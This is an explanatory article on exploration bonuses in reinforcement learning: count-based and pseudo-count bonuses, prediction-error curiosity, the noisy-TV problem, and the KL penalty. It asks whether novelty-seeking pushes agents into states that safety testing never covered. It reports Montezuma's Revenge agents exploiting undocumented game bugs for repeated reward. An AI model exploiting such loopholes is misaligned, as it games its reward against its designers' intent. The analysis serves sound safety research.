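# Exploration bonuses and curiosity in AI agents, and whether they lead to untested states

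## What an exploration bonus is, and what makes a state untested

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a learning program gets for reaching situations that are new to it, added to the reward for its task. The idea dates from around 1990, and papers also call it intrinsic reward, intrinsic motivation or artificial curiosity. It is usually used when the task reward is so rare that a program trying things at random would almost never find it, such as in a maze with one prize at the far end or a video game in which the first points come after a long series of correct moves. The same difficulty arises when language models learn to reason through long problems, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes rewards for novelty among five strategies for making such models search more widely.

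The safety worry is that developers check that an agent behaves safely only in situations they thought of or collected, while a novelty bonus pushes the agent towards situations unlike those it has already encountered. Whether the agent reaches a situation nobody has checked depends partly on what the bonus measures.

### States, actions, rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step it is in some *state* (a position in the maze, a screen of the game), it takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training tries to raise the expected *return*, which Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues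 (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define for open-ended tasks as the sum of all rewards with the later ones discounted:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its full value, so it can influence what the agent does now.

An agent sees only the reward for the action it took, not which action was best, so it is risky to keep repeating the action with the best rewards so far. Kaelbling (1996), in *Greedy Strategies*, points out that a little early bad luck can permanently stop the agent from collecting data on the best action. Suppose one lever pays out half the time and another pays out four times in five, and the agent tries each once. One time in ten, the worse lever pays and the better one doesn't. An agent that always picks the lever with the higher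 average so far will then pull the worse lever forever. That lever's average can fall but never reaches zero, and the better lever's average stays at zero because the agent never pulls it again.

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it take a random action now and then. This is slow in large problems, and Amin and colleagues add that in real systems such as robots it can mean picking unsafe actions repeatedly, because a random choice ignores what the agent has already tried. An exploration bonus has the advantage of taking this history into account.

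### The bonus and what it can measure

The general form is a sum:

total reward = task reward + w × bonus

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum of this kind as the main way to combine the two. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) allows the weight w to shrink as training goes on. A typical bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state, so the agent earns 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Because the bonus is part of the return, the agent learns to plan for it. It will cross a long stretch of familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one, which an agent acting randomly would do only by luck.

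With an exploration bonus, the agent maximises the sum of its task reward and the bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) states formally that the best policy for this sum need not be the best policy for the task reward. Caron and colleagues worry mainly about bonuses that persist, and argue for ones that fade to zero on their own once the agent understands its surroundings. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) instead converts the bonus into a form that provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in tasks that come to an end.

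Bonuses differ in what they measure:

- Rarity is how seldom the agent has met a state, by an actual count or by an estimate of one (a pseudo-count).
- Surprise is how badly the agent predicted what came next.
- Learning progress is how much the agent's predictions improved after the new experience.
- Information gain is how far an observation changed the agent's beliefs about which of several possible worlds it is in.

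*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that the last two are closely related. Surprise and learning progress are easier to tell apart. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a separate bonus for each, and both produced efficient exploration on several hard benchmarks.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a small example to show how much the designer's choice of bonus matters. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play keeps the display running, with a digit set by the agent's button presses and a random colour, and the agent already knows the rule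 behind both. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode. An agent that maximises a count bonus over 64 steps or more always chooses play, because a live display gives it a wider spread of observations. An agent that maximises surprise also chooses play, because each random colour is as hard to guess as the one before. An agent that maximises discounted information gain chooses inspection. These results describe an ideal maximiser of each bonus and involve no training. Without discounting, information gain over unlimited time no longer favours inspection, because an agent that only waits and listens eventually collects the same two bits.

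### Ignorance and noise

The alarm example depends on the difference between *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data removes, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself and remains however much data is collected. If someone flips a roughly fair coin a hundred times, the estimate of its bias has a standard error of about five percentage points. After ten thousand flips, the error is about half a point, but the next flip is still just as hard to predict.

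Caron and colleagues measure the epistemic part as information gain, which is the entropy (spread) of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy after it. They prove that a bonus of this type goes to zero as the agent becomes certain of how its environment works. Raw prediction error has no such guarantee, and an agent rewarded for it may keep watching pure noise, which is the noisy-TV problem. The coin example also explains the square root in the count bonus. The error of an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so 1/√N roughly measures how much the agent still has to learn about a state.

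### Learned safeguards and untested states

Some safe behaviour comes from a hard constraint, such as a switch that cuts the power when a robot arm crosses a line, whatever the arm was doing beforehand. A *learned safeguard* is safe behaviour that comes from training examples, such as a language model's refusal to explain how to make a poison or a driving agent's habit of slowing down near children. An *untested state* is one that is rare or absent in the data developers used to train and evaluate those safeguards.

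The arithmetic of the coin applies here too. If an agent refuses one kind of request in all of 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind is below about 0.1%. Ten tests without a failure only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 26%, and without any tests the tester can't set a limit. Training has the same weakness, because a few examples put little pressure on the network to get the behaviour right. Even in a state it has no examples for, the network quite often generalises well enough to behave acceptably. A shortage of examples therefore leaves nobody with good grounds for confidence in the safeguard, but it doesn't mean the safeguard will fail.

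An exploration bonus measures novelty against the agent's own history, either where it has been or what its own model can predict, whereas whether a state is untested depends on the developers' data. A state can therefore be new to the agent even if the safety tests cover it thoroughly. After a million steps of exploration, the agent may also know a state so well that it earns almost no bonus there, though no test ever included that state.

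### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Developers often penalise a policy for drifting from an earlier or trusted one, called the *reference policy*. For a language model, this is usually the model as it stood before the current stage of training. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this the most popular choice in training on human preferences as of 2026.

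In words: take an answer that the trained policy produces, work out how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. In symbols, for a prompt x, answers y, trained policy π and reference π_ref, the definition in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) amounts to

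KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

and training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm for a whole answer splits into one term per token, so the penalty can also apply token by token; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives both versions.

The measure is asymmetric, which matters for exploration because it can grow much larger when a policy takes up actions the reference rarely takes than when it drops actions the reference often takes. Suppose there are two actions, and the trained policy takes each half the time. If the reference takes one of them one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 2.8 (with natural logarithms). If the reference takes it one time in a million, the divergence is 6.2, and if the reference never takes it, the divergence is infinite. But a policy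 that completely drops an action the reference took half the time has a divergence of only 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a penalty for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference.

The smaller β is, the less the penalty restrains the policy. The ideal policy under the objective above multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a thousand and earns one point more than every alternative. Its probability rises to about 0.27% with β = 1, and to about 96% with β = 0.1.

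Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that did better without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removal "often unwise" because optimisation without any constraint often leads to incoherent text, though it acknowledges that the penalty also limits how far a model can move. Both arguments are about performance. For safety, the penalty is limited because its formula compares probabilities of actions and doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a state. If the reference policy would behave badly in an unfamiliar state, staying close to it gives no protection.

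### Curious in training, curious afterwards

"The agent seeks novelty" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can mean that the bonus steers the agent during training. Any working bonus does this, and it matters for safety when the agent trains somewhere it can cause damage. The finished agent need not inherit anything from the bonus. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), an exploration policy receives the bonus and gathers the data, and a separate policy learns from that data using only the task reward.

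It can also mean that the trained agent keeps exploring once the bonus is gone. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small language-model agents in text worlds such as a simulated household. One training run in six rewarded the agent for how much of a checklist of places, objects and uses it discovered, with a KL penalty in the same objective; the other runs rewarded finished tasks. The agents then attempted ordinary tasks with no separate exploration phase. Among failed attempts, the exploration-trained agent had an information-seeking rate of 7.5%, against 1.0% for an agent trained on tasks alone, and it repeated itself far less (24.9% against 63.4%). Some of the exploratory behavior therefore carried over, but the figures cover only failed attempts, and looking around when stuck is a useful skill that an agent can have without seeking novelty for its own sake.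 *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that habits of exploration carried over to unseen tasks without further training. Agents can also learn such habits without a novelty bonus. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on task reward summed over several attempts at the same task, so that exploring in the first attempt could help in a later one, and the agents continued to explore at test time.

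In the strongest sense, an agent has an exploration bonus if it still earns reward for novelty after deployment. This requires either that the network's weights keep updating on a reward that includes the bonus, or that a planner adds the bonus when it scores possible courses of action, as the planner of Caron and colleagues does. A language model with frozen weights and no such planner receives no reward in use, whatever it received in training.

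### Rare and dangerous

Most states that an agent has never visited are unremarkable, such as another empty room or another arrangement of digits on a display, and many dangerous states, such as busy roads, are common. Bista treats exploration as necessary and, in real systems, sometimes dangerous. A bonus leads to harm only if it brings the agent to a state that is rare in both the safety data and the agent's own history, the safeguard fails there, and the failure does damage that nobody can reverse in time. The bonus itself affects only where the agent goes. Assessing the risk for a given agent therefore requires knowing whether the states its bonus counts as novel are ones that the data behind its safeguards barely cover, and whether anything about those states makes a failure likely or seriously harmful.

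## Visit counts as a reward: pseudo-counts in Montezuma's Revenge

The simplest exploration bonus depends only on how often the agent has already done something. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed an agent that keeps a table with one row for each pair of a state and an action. From its records the agent estimates what each pair pays and where it leads, and then scores each pair:

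score(s, a) = average reward so far + γ × expected score of the best next action + β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β is a constant that the designer sets. The agent always takes the action with the highest score. The score of the next action includes that action's own bonus, so the agent plans for novelty as well as for reward.

### Optimism under uncertainty

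The formula treats every option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. Since β/√n shrinks at the same rate as the error of an average, the average plus β/√n is roughly the top of the range in which the true value could lie. The option with the highest top is close to the best available if its range is narrow, and trying it teaches the agent a lot if its range is wide.

The bonus corrects for the bad luck in the earlier example of two levers, where the worse lever gave a reward on its first pull and the better one didn't. With β = 1, the worse lever starts with a score of 2 and the better one with a score of 1. The agent pulls the worse lever, and its average drifts towards one half while its bonus shrinks. After about six pulls its score typically drops below 1, and the agent goes back to the better lever. With a fixed β, a long enough run of bad luck could still make the agent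 abandon the better lever for good. The classical bonus for such problems, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives as √(2 log t / n), prevents this by growing slowly with the total number of pulls t.

The bonus β/√n is undefined for an action the agent has never tried, because n is zero. Strehl and Littman start every score at 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return when no single reward exceeds 1. At γ = 0.99, this is 100. The agent therefore assumes that an untried action leads to the best possible future until it has evidence otherwise.

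Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, such an agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, a limit that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases its bonuses on the same requirement, that the estimate stays above the true value with high probability. It also includes a version that tightens the margin by using the variance of the outcomes.

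The proof has two safety gaps. It limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, but not their timing or severity. It also compares each step with the best the agent could do from its current state, so an agent that has badly damaged itself still counts as nearly optimal if it does as well as its damaged state allows.

### From a probability to a count

A table of visit counts works for a small maze, but in a video game the state is a picture. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, shrank each Atari screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels with eight shades, and the number of possible pictures still has about 1,600 digits. Moving one car makes a new picture. Almost every screen the agent meets has a count of zero and earns the same bonus, so the agent has no reason to go one way rather than another.

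Their solution starts from a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Call the probability of a screen ρ, and call it ρ′ after the model has seen that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, with N visits to this screen out of a total of n, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues require both equations to hold for any density model and solve them for N and n. Substituting N = ρn into the second equation gives n(ρ′ − ρ) = 1 − ρ′, and therefore

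N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the *pseudo-count*. Viteri and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, with four possible labels and a predictor that adds one to each label's count before converting the counts to probabilities. Suppose two of its first six observations had a particular label. Then ρ = (2 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 3/10, and one more observation of that label gives ρ′ = 4/11. The difference ρ′ − ρ is 7/110 and 1 − ρ′ is 7/11, so n = 10 and N = 3. The pseudo-count is one more than the true count because the predictor added one to every label's count. The bonus 1/√N is about 0.58, compared with 1 for a label that has never appeared.

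When the probabilities are tiny, as they are for whole screens, the pseudo-count depends only on the relative rise in probability. If one more visit raises a screen's probability by 10%, its pseudo-count is about 10, and if the rise is 1%, it is about 100. When the model has little left to learn about a screen, another visit barely changes its estimate, so the pseudo-count is high.

The method depends on the model assigning a screen a higher probability after training on it. If the probability fell instead, the pseudo-count would be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory requires the model's learning rate to fall over time, because if each new screen kept changing the model sharply, familiar screens would look new.

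Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a model that mixes several candidate models, the information gain from an observation is at most 1/N. Earlier theory had shown that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N can explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, which is a reason to prefer a bonus that shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N.

Visiting one screen also raises the pseudo-counts of similar screens. In a test on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, researchers had the chicken alternate between long periods of waiting at the bottom and long periods of walking up. The pseudo-count for reaching the top rose slightly during a waiting period, even though the chicken never got there, because the two kinds of screen look partly alike. This generalization makes pseudo-counts useful, but it also means that an agent can earn a small bonus on its first visit to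 a dangerous state that resembles safe ones, and a large bonus for reaching a harmless state that looks unusual.

### The experiment in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which an explorer searches an underground pyramid for keys and treasure. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms with locked doors and deadly traps, and the player must visit at least 15 of the rooms to finish it. Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero because pressing buttons at random almost never gets an agent past the traps to a reward.

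Bellemare and colleagues gave a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the return of each action from the screen, a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100. They tested it on five games that are hard to explore, with five training runs for each method. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent learned to travel consistently through 15 rooms within 50 million frames (about 230 hours of play). One run was reliably scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than anyone had reported before. The researchers also changed how the network learned from its returns, which helped with and without the bonus, but the agent without the bonus saw far fewer rooms.

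Later systems went much further. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents finished the first level in 2018 and 2019 with about 14,000 points, one of them using random network distillation. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that averaged 43,791 points without information specific to the game. Given the agent's room, position, level and keys, the program averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million.

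That program, Go-Explore, doesn't reward the agent for novelty. It stores the states it has found, restores the game to one of them, explores from there with random actions, and later trains a policy on the best recordings. Ecoffet and colleagues compared it with a count bonus that used the same description of states, in a simulated task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf. The count-bonus agent found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore needed for its exploration. The count-bonus agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so a bonus for reaching a state doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it.

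### Bugs that exploration found

The game also gives some direct evidence on whether thorough exploration reaches untested situations. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the same program, reports that the search found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". The highest-scoring route exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bug, which nobody had documented even though people had studied the game for decades. If the agent jumps from a rope and hits a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this forever. The researchers had to add a check that discarded any copy of the agent that had triggered the bug.

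Both discoveries came from searches that save and copy game states, so they are weaker evidence about a policy trained with a count bonus. Exploration found the bug in both cases, but the task reward also played a large part, because the points made the bug worth repeating. None of these agents had a learned safeguard that could fail, and the game could always be restarted. Still, a program built to explore found a bug that had gone unnoticed for so long in such a heavily studied game, which makes it a good example of an untested state.

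### How long a bonus outweighs a harm

Suppose that each visit to a hazard costs the agent c in reward, and that the n-th visit earns a bonus of β/√n. The bonus exceeds the cost as long as

β/√n > c, or equivalently n < (β/c)²

With β = 1 and c = 0.2, the two are equal at 25 visits. With c = 0.05, they are equal at 400.

The smaller harm adds up to more damage. By the break-even point, the agent has caused harm of (β/c)² × c = β²/c, which is 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. A designer who sets a low penalty for minor damage may therefore get more of it than one who sets a high penalty.

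This calculation treats the hazard as a single state and assumes that the alternative has no value. If other new states give bonuses too, the agent leaves sooner. If unexplored rooms lie behind the hazard, the agent has reason to keep passing through, because the bonuses in those rooms count towards its return. The real number of visits can also be higher than calculated, because pseudo-counts can be lower than real counts. In the *Freeway* test they were a fraction of the real counts, and if a pseudo-count grows at a tenth of the real rate, 25 pseudo-visits correspond to 250 real ones.

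A fading bonus limits small, repeated harms if the reward penalises them. It gives no protection against harm done on the first visit, when the bonus is highest, and that harm may be irreversible. An agent that has never met the hazard can predict the penalty only if its network has generalised correctly from other states. Strehl and Littman's agent uses a table, so it can't generalise and instead assumes the best possible outcome.

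### Counts over a lifetime and counts within an episode

So far n has been a *global* count, which includes all visits since training began. An *episodic* count resets to zero at the start of each episode, which is one attempt at the task or one play of the game. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) shows that each can fail where the other works.

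In one test, the agent had to cross several rooms with lava walls, and touching a wall ended the episode. Both bonuses depended on how often the agent had visited each position on the map. With a single map, the agent earned a reward of 0.99 with the global bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. With ten maps, the global score fell to 0.02. With a new map every episode, the global score was 0.00 and the episodic score was 0.87. Global counts carry over between maps, so an agent that has visited the top-left corner of earlier maps loses its bonus for that corner on a map it has never seen.

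The result reversed in a fixed maze of corridors, most of them dead ends. With the global bonus, the average reward was 0.96, because the bonus for a dead end ran out and the agent tried another corridor. With the episodic bonus, the average was 0.10, because every long corridor gave the same bonus in every episode. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two bonuses was more robust than using either alone.

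The choice between global and episodic counts also affects how often an agent has reason to visit a hazard. A global bonus for visiting the hazard eventually falls below the penalty and stays there. An episodic bonus resets each episode, so an agent with β = 1 and a penalty of c = 0.2 could find 25 visits worthwhile in every episode throughout training. The version that Henaff and colleagues used rewards only the first visit in each episode, so one visit per episode could still be worthwhile.

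Touching a hazard like the lava, however, ends the episode, and the agent loses all the novelty bonuses it could still have collected. The bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to stay alive, but no reason to avoid harming people or damaging property if it can carry on afterwards.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a bonus designed not to disappear during training. The agent stores the states of the current episode and estimates the visit count n from the stored states most similar to the present one. It multiplies 1/√n by a factor between 1 and 5 that measures novelty over the whole of training. This factor fades to 1, but the episodic part remains. The same network also learns a policy for a bonus weight of zero, so a user can switch off exploration in the finished agent by selecting that policy. *Agent57* (2020) added a controller that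 adjusts the preference for novelty during training, and became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

### Little gain outside a few games

Count bonuses became prominent largely because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and they help much less elsewhere. Ali Taïga and colleagues gave one strong learning agent, called Rainbow, several bonuses in turn and compared each with occasional random actions. They trained on the full Atari collection for 200 million frames per game, with five runs each. Some of the average scores for pseudo-counts, using the same kind of simple density model as the 2016 experiment, were:

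| Game | Random actions | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 |
| Up N Down | 38,976 | 14,959 |
| Elevator Action | 75,946 | 0 |

*Gravitar* and *Private Eye* are among the seven games that researchers had identified as hard to explore, with rare rewards, so the bonus doesn't reliably help even in games where it should. On the six games other than *Montezuma's Revenge*, no bonus did visibly better than random actions. A neural density model didn't help either, scoring 4,652 on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

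Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, and the overall result stayed the same, so tuning for Montezuma's Revenge alone probably doesn't explain it. Training for a billion frames didn't change the result either.

Bellemare and colleagues had found a broader benefit in 2016. Of the 60 games they tested, a different learning agent failed to do much better than random play on 15 without the bonus and on 10 with it. The two results are compatible if a bonus mainly helps weaker learning agents. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this explanation, noting that Rainbow replays rare and important experiences more often, which may already provide some of the bonus's benefit.

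The scores in the table don't show how far the agents travelled. A low score can mean that a bonus failed to move the agent, or that it moved the agent away from the task and into states that give no reward. The second possibility is more worrying for safety.

### Count bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often estimate counts without a density model. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains one popular method, the coin-flipping network. Each time a state appears, the program flips a set of coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips it has seen for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits the square is 1/n on average, and taking the square root gives the usual 1/√n bonus. Using many coins makes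 the estimate less noisy.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* uses these estimates to guide a search through a language model's possible lines of reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) uses the same kind of network to add a bonus to the reward when training language models to reason. In both, the network counts the model's internal representations of the text, so two differently worded passages can share a count if the model represents them similarly.

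Counts can also direct an agent without serving as a reward. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) uses them to pick a destination at the edge of the region the agent has explored, and the agent travels there before turning to its main task. The familiarity of a state visited N times is N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 after one visit and 0.9 after nine, and the familiarity of a route is the product of the values for its states. A route through ten states with nine visits each has a familiarity of only 0.35, so the agent keeps practising long routes before it moves on. The method gives priority to destinations that are neither very familiar nor completely new. The program chooses each destination before the agent sets out, so a designer could remove dangerous ones from the list, but only if someone already knows they are dangerous.

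## Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy-TV problem

In prediction-error curiosity, the agent learns to predict what each of its actions will lead to, and the bonus is the size of its error. Familiar states should be easy to predict, so a large error suggests something new. This method doesn't need visit counts, real or estimated.

An agent can keep earning a prediction-error bonus from pure randomness, such as static on a television. This weakness is called the noisy-TV problem. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and a fix that works also changes where the agent goes, which affects its chance of reaching untested states.

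### Two proposals from 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber published both the basic idea and the first repair in 1991. In each design a controller chooses the actions, and a world model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the two rewards in the same notation. The first is the world model's error, meaning the distance between the state it predicted and the state that followed:

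reward = error

The second is the fall in that error when the model trains on what it has just seen:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the second design as a system that tries to create situations where it expects to learn something. The system combined four networks with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Schmidhuber reports that, in an artificial environment with random outcomes, it could beat earlier systems that trained their world models by methods such as random search.

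Rewarding learning progress solves the noisy-TV problem in principle, because no amount of training makes static easier to predict, so the agent earns no reward for watching it. But progress proved hard to measure in large problems. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They instead rewarded the prediction error itself and changed what the agent has to predict.

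### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels will never predict the leaves' movement accurately, so it will stay curious about them even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change the agent's view into things it controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (a car with another driver), and things that do neither (the leaves). A good bonus should respond to the first two and ignore the third.

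The Intrinsic Curiosity Module tries to achieve this by learning a compressed description of each state:

1. An encoder turns the state, which is four consecutive grey frames of 42 by 42 pixels, into 288 numbers called features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the features of the current state, together with the action, and predicts the features of the next state.
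4. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

All these networks train while the agent explores. Without the inverse model, the encoder would be trained only to make the forward model's predictions easier. It could then give every state the same features, which would make the bonus zero everywhere.

The inverse model also filters out noise. The leaves move the same way whichever button the agent presses, so their positions don't help the inverse model predict the button. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to record them, and the forward model never has to predict them. With this bonus and no task reward, an agent crossed a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. In a three-dimensional maze from the game *Doom*, another agent learned to walk along corridors without bumping into the walls, and it kept this skill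 on a new map with new textures.

The filter fails if the agent can switch the noise on. Suppose the agent has a remote control that picks a random channel with each press. A change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model predicts the agent's actions better if the features include something about the picture. The forward model then has to predict a random channel, which it can't do.

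The encoder may also remove too much. A car that approaches at the same speed whatever the agent does reveals little about the agent's last action, so the encoder could leave it out, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible drawback of such features. An agent might then have no curiosity about a hazard that doesn't respond to its actions.

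### A television in a maze

That study trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. With inverse-model features, the curious agent scored more points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a fixed random network, which isn't trained to filter anything out, the figure was 70%. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

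Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV problem in these games, so they created one in a maze of nine rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start. It could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Without a curiosity bonus, it never found the goal. With the bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

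The television drastically slowed learning with both the random features and the inverse-model features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. The task reward may have helped, because once an agent has stumbled on the goal, that reward competes with the curiosity reward from the television.

The study explains that even with a perfect model, the average surprise at a random event equals the event's entropy, so the agent will prefer the most random events it can find. A deterministic process can have the same effect if the model is too small, learns badly or lacks relevant information, because the model's predictions will still be wrong. For example, a busy street might attract an agent with a weak model as a noisy TV would.

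### Stuck between two rooms

The same problem occurred in *Montezuma's Revenge*, even without a television in the game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, again described by features from a fixed random network. The game sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated the previous action. Researchers add this randomness, called "sticky actions", to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

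By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't know whether the next screen would show the same room or the other one, because that depended on whether the game added an extra step.

A little algebra shows why the boundary was so attractive. Suppose there are two possible next screens, a distance D apart in the features, and the second appears with probability q. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two, and its expected squared error is

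q(1 − q) × D²

Inside a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small, but at the boundary a repeated action replaces the whole screen. The bonus is therefore far larger at the boundary, even though the randomness is the same in both places.

This agent's mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any bonus and 8,152 for one with random network distillation, whose prediction task contains no randomness. In *Private Eye*, where the agent fell into a similar pattern, the prediction-error bonus lowered the score from 105 to 33, but in *Venture* it raised the score from 0 to 1,712. The designer may not know in advance whether the bonus will help or hurt in a particular game.

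The paper separates four causes of a large prediction error: too little data, randomness in the world, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best model. More experience would help only with the first. Most fixes try to reward the agent only for error that comes from too little data.

### Paying for progress

The 1991 reward for progress measures the error before and after training on the same observation, so an agent can earn reward from noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a coin whose result is 0 or 1, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If the coin comes up 1, the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent earns a reward of 0.05, although it has learned nothing about the next toss. If the step size stays the same, the agent will earn some reward on every toss.

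Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by using two networks, in a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. The first predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. The second looks at the current observation and action and predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

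Because of the logarithms, an update that halves the error gives a reward of about 0.69 whether the error was large or small. Once the model has settled on the coin, the expected error before an update equals the average error after it, so the average reward is zero, although a single toss can give slightly more or less.

Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and a simplified relation between the error and the probability of the data. It also gives only a lower bound on the reward, so the reward could still be large when the information gain is small.

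In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, one transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and the other led from a 1 to a random digit between 2 and 9. The bonus for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. An older method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two transitions different bonuses.

A more demanding test used *Mountain Car*, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hou and colleagues added a control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers, which makes it a television with a remote control. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

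| Bonus | No noise | Noise on demand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
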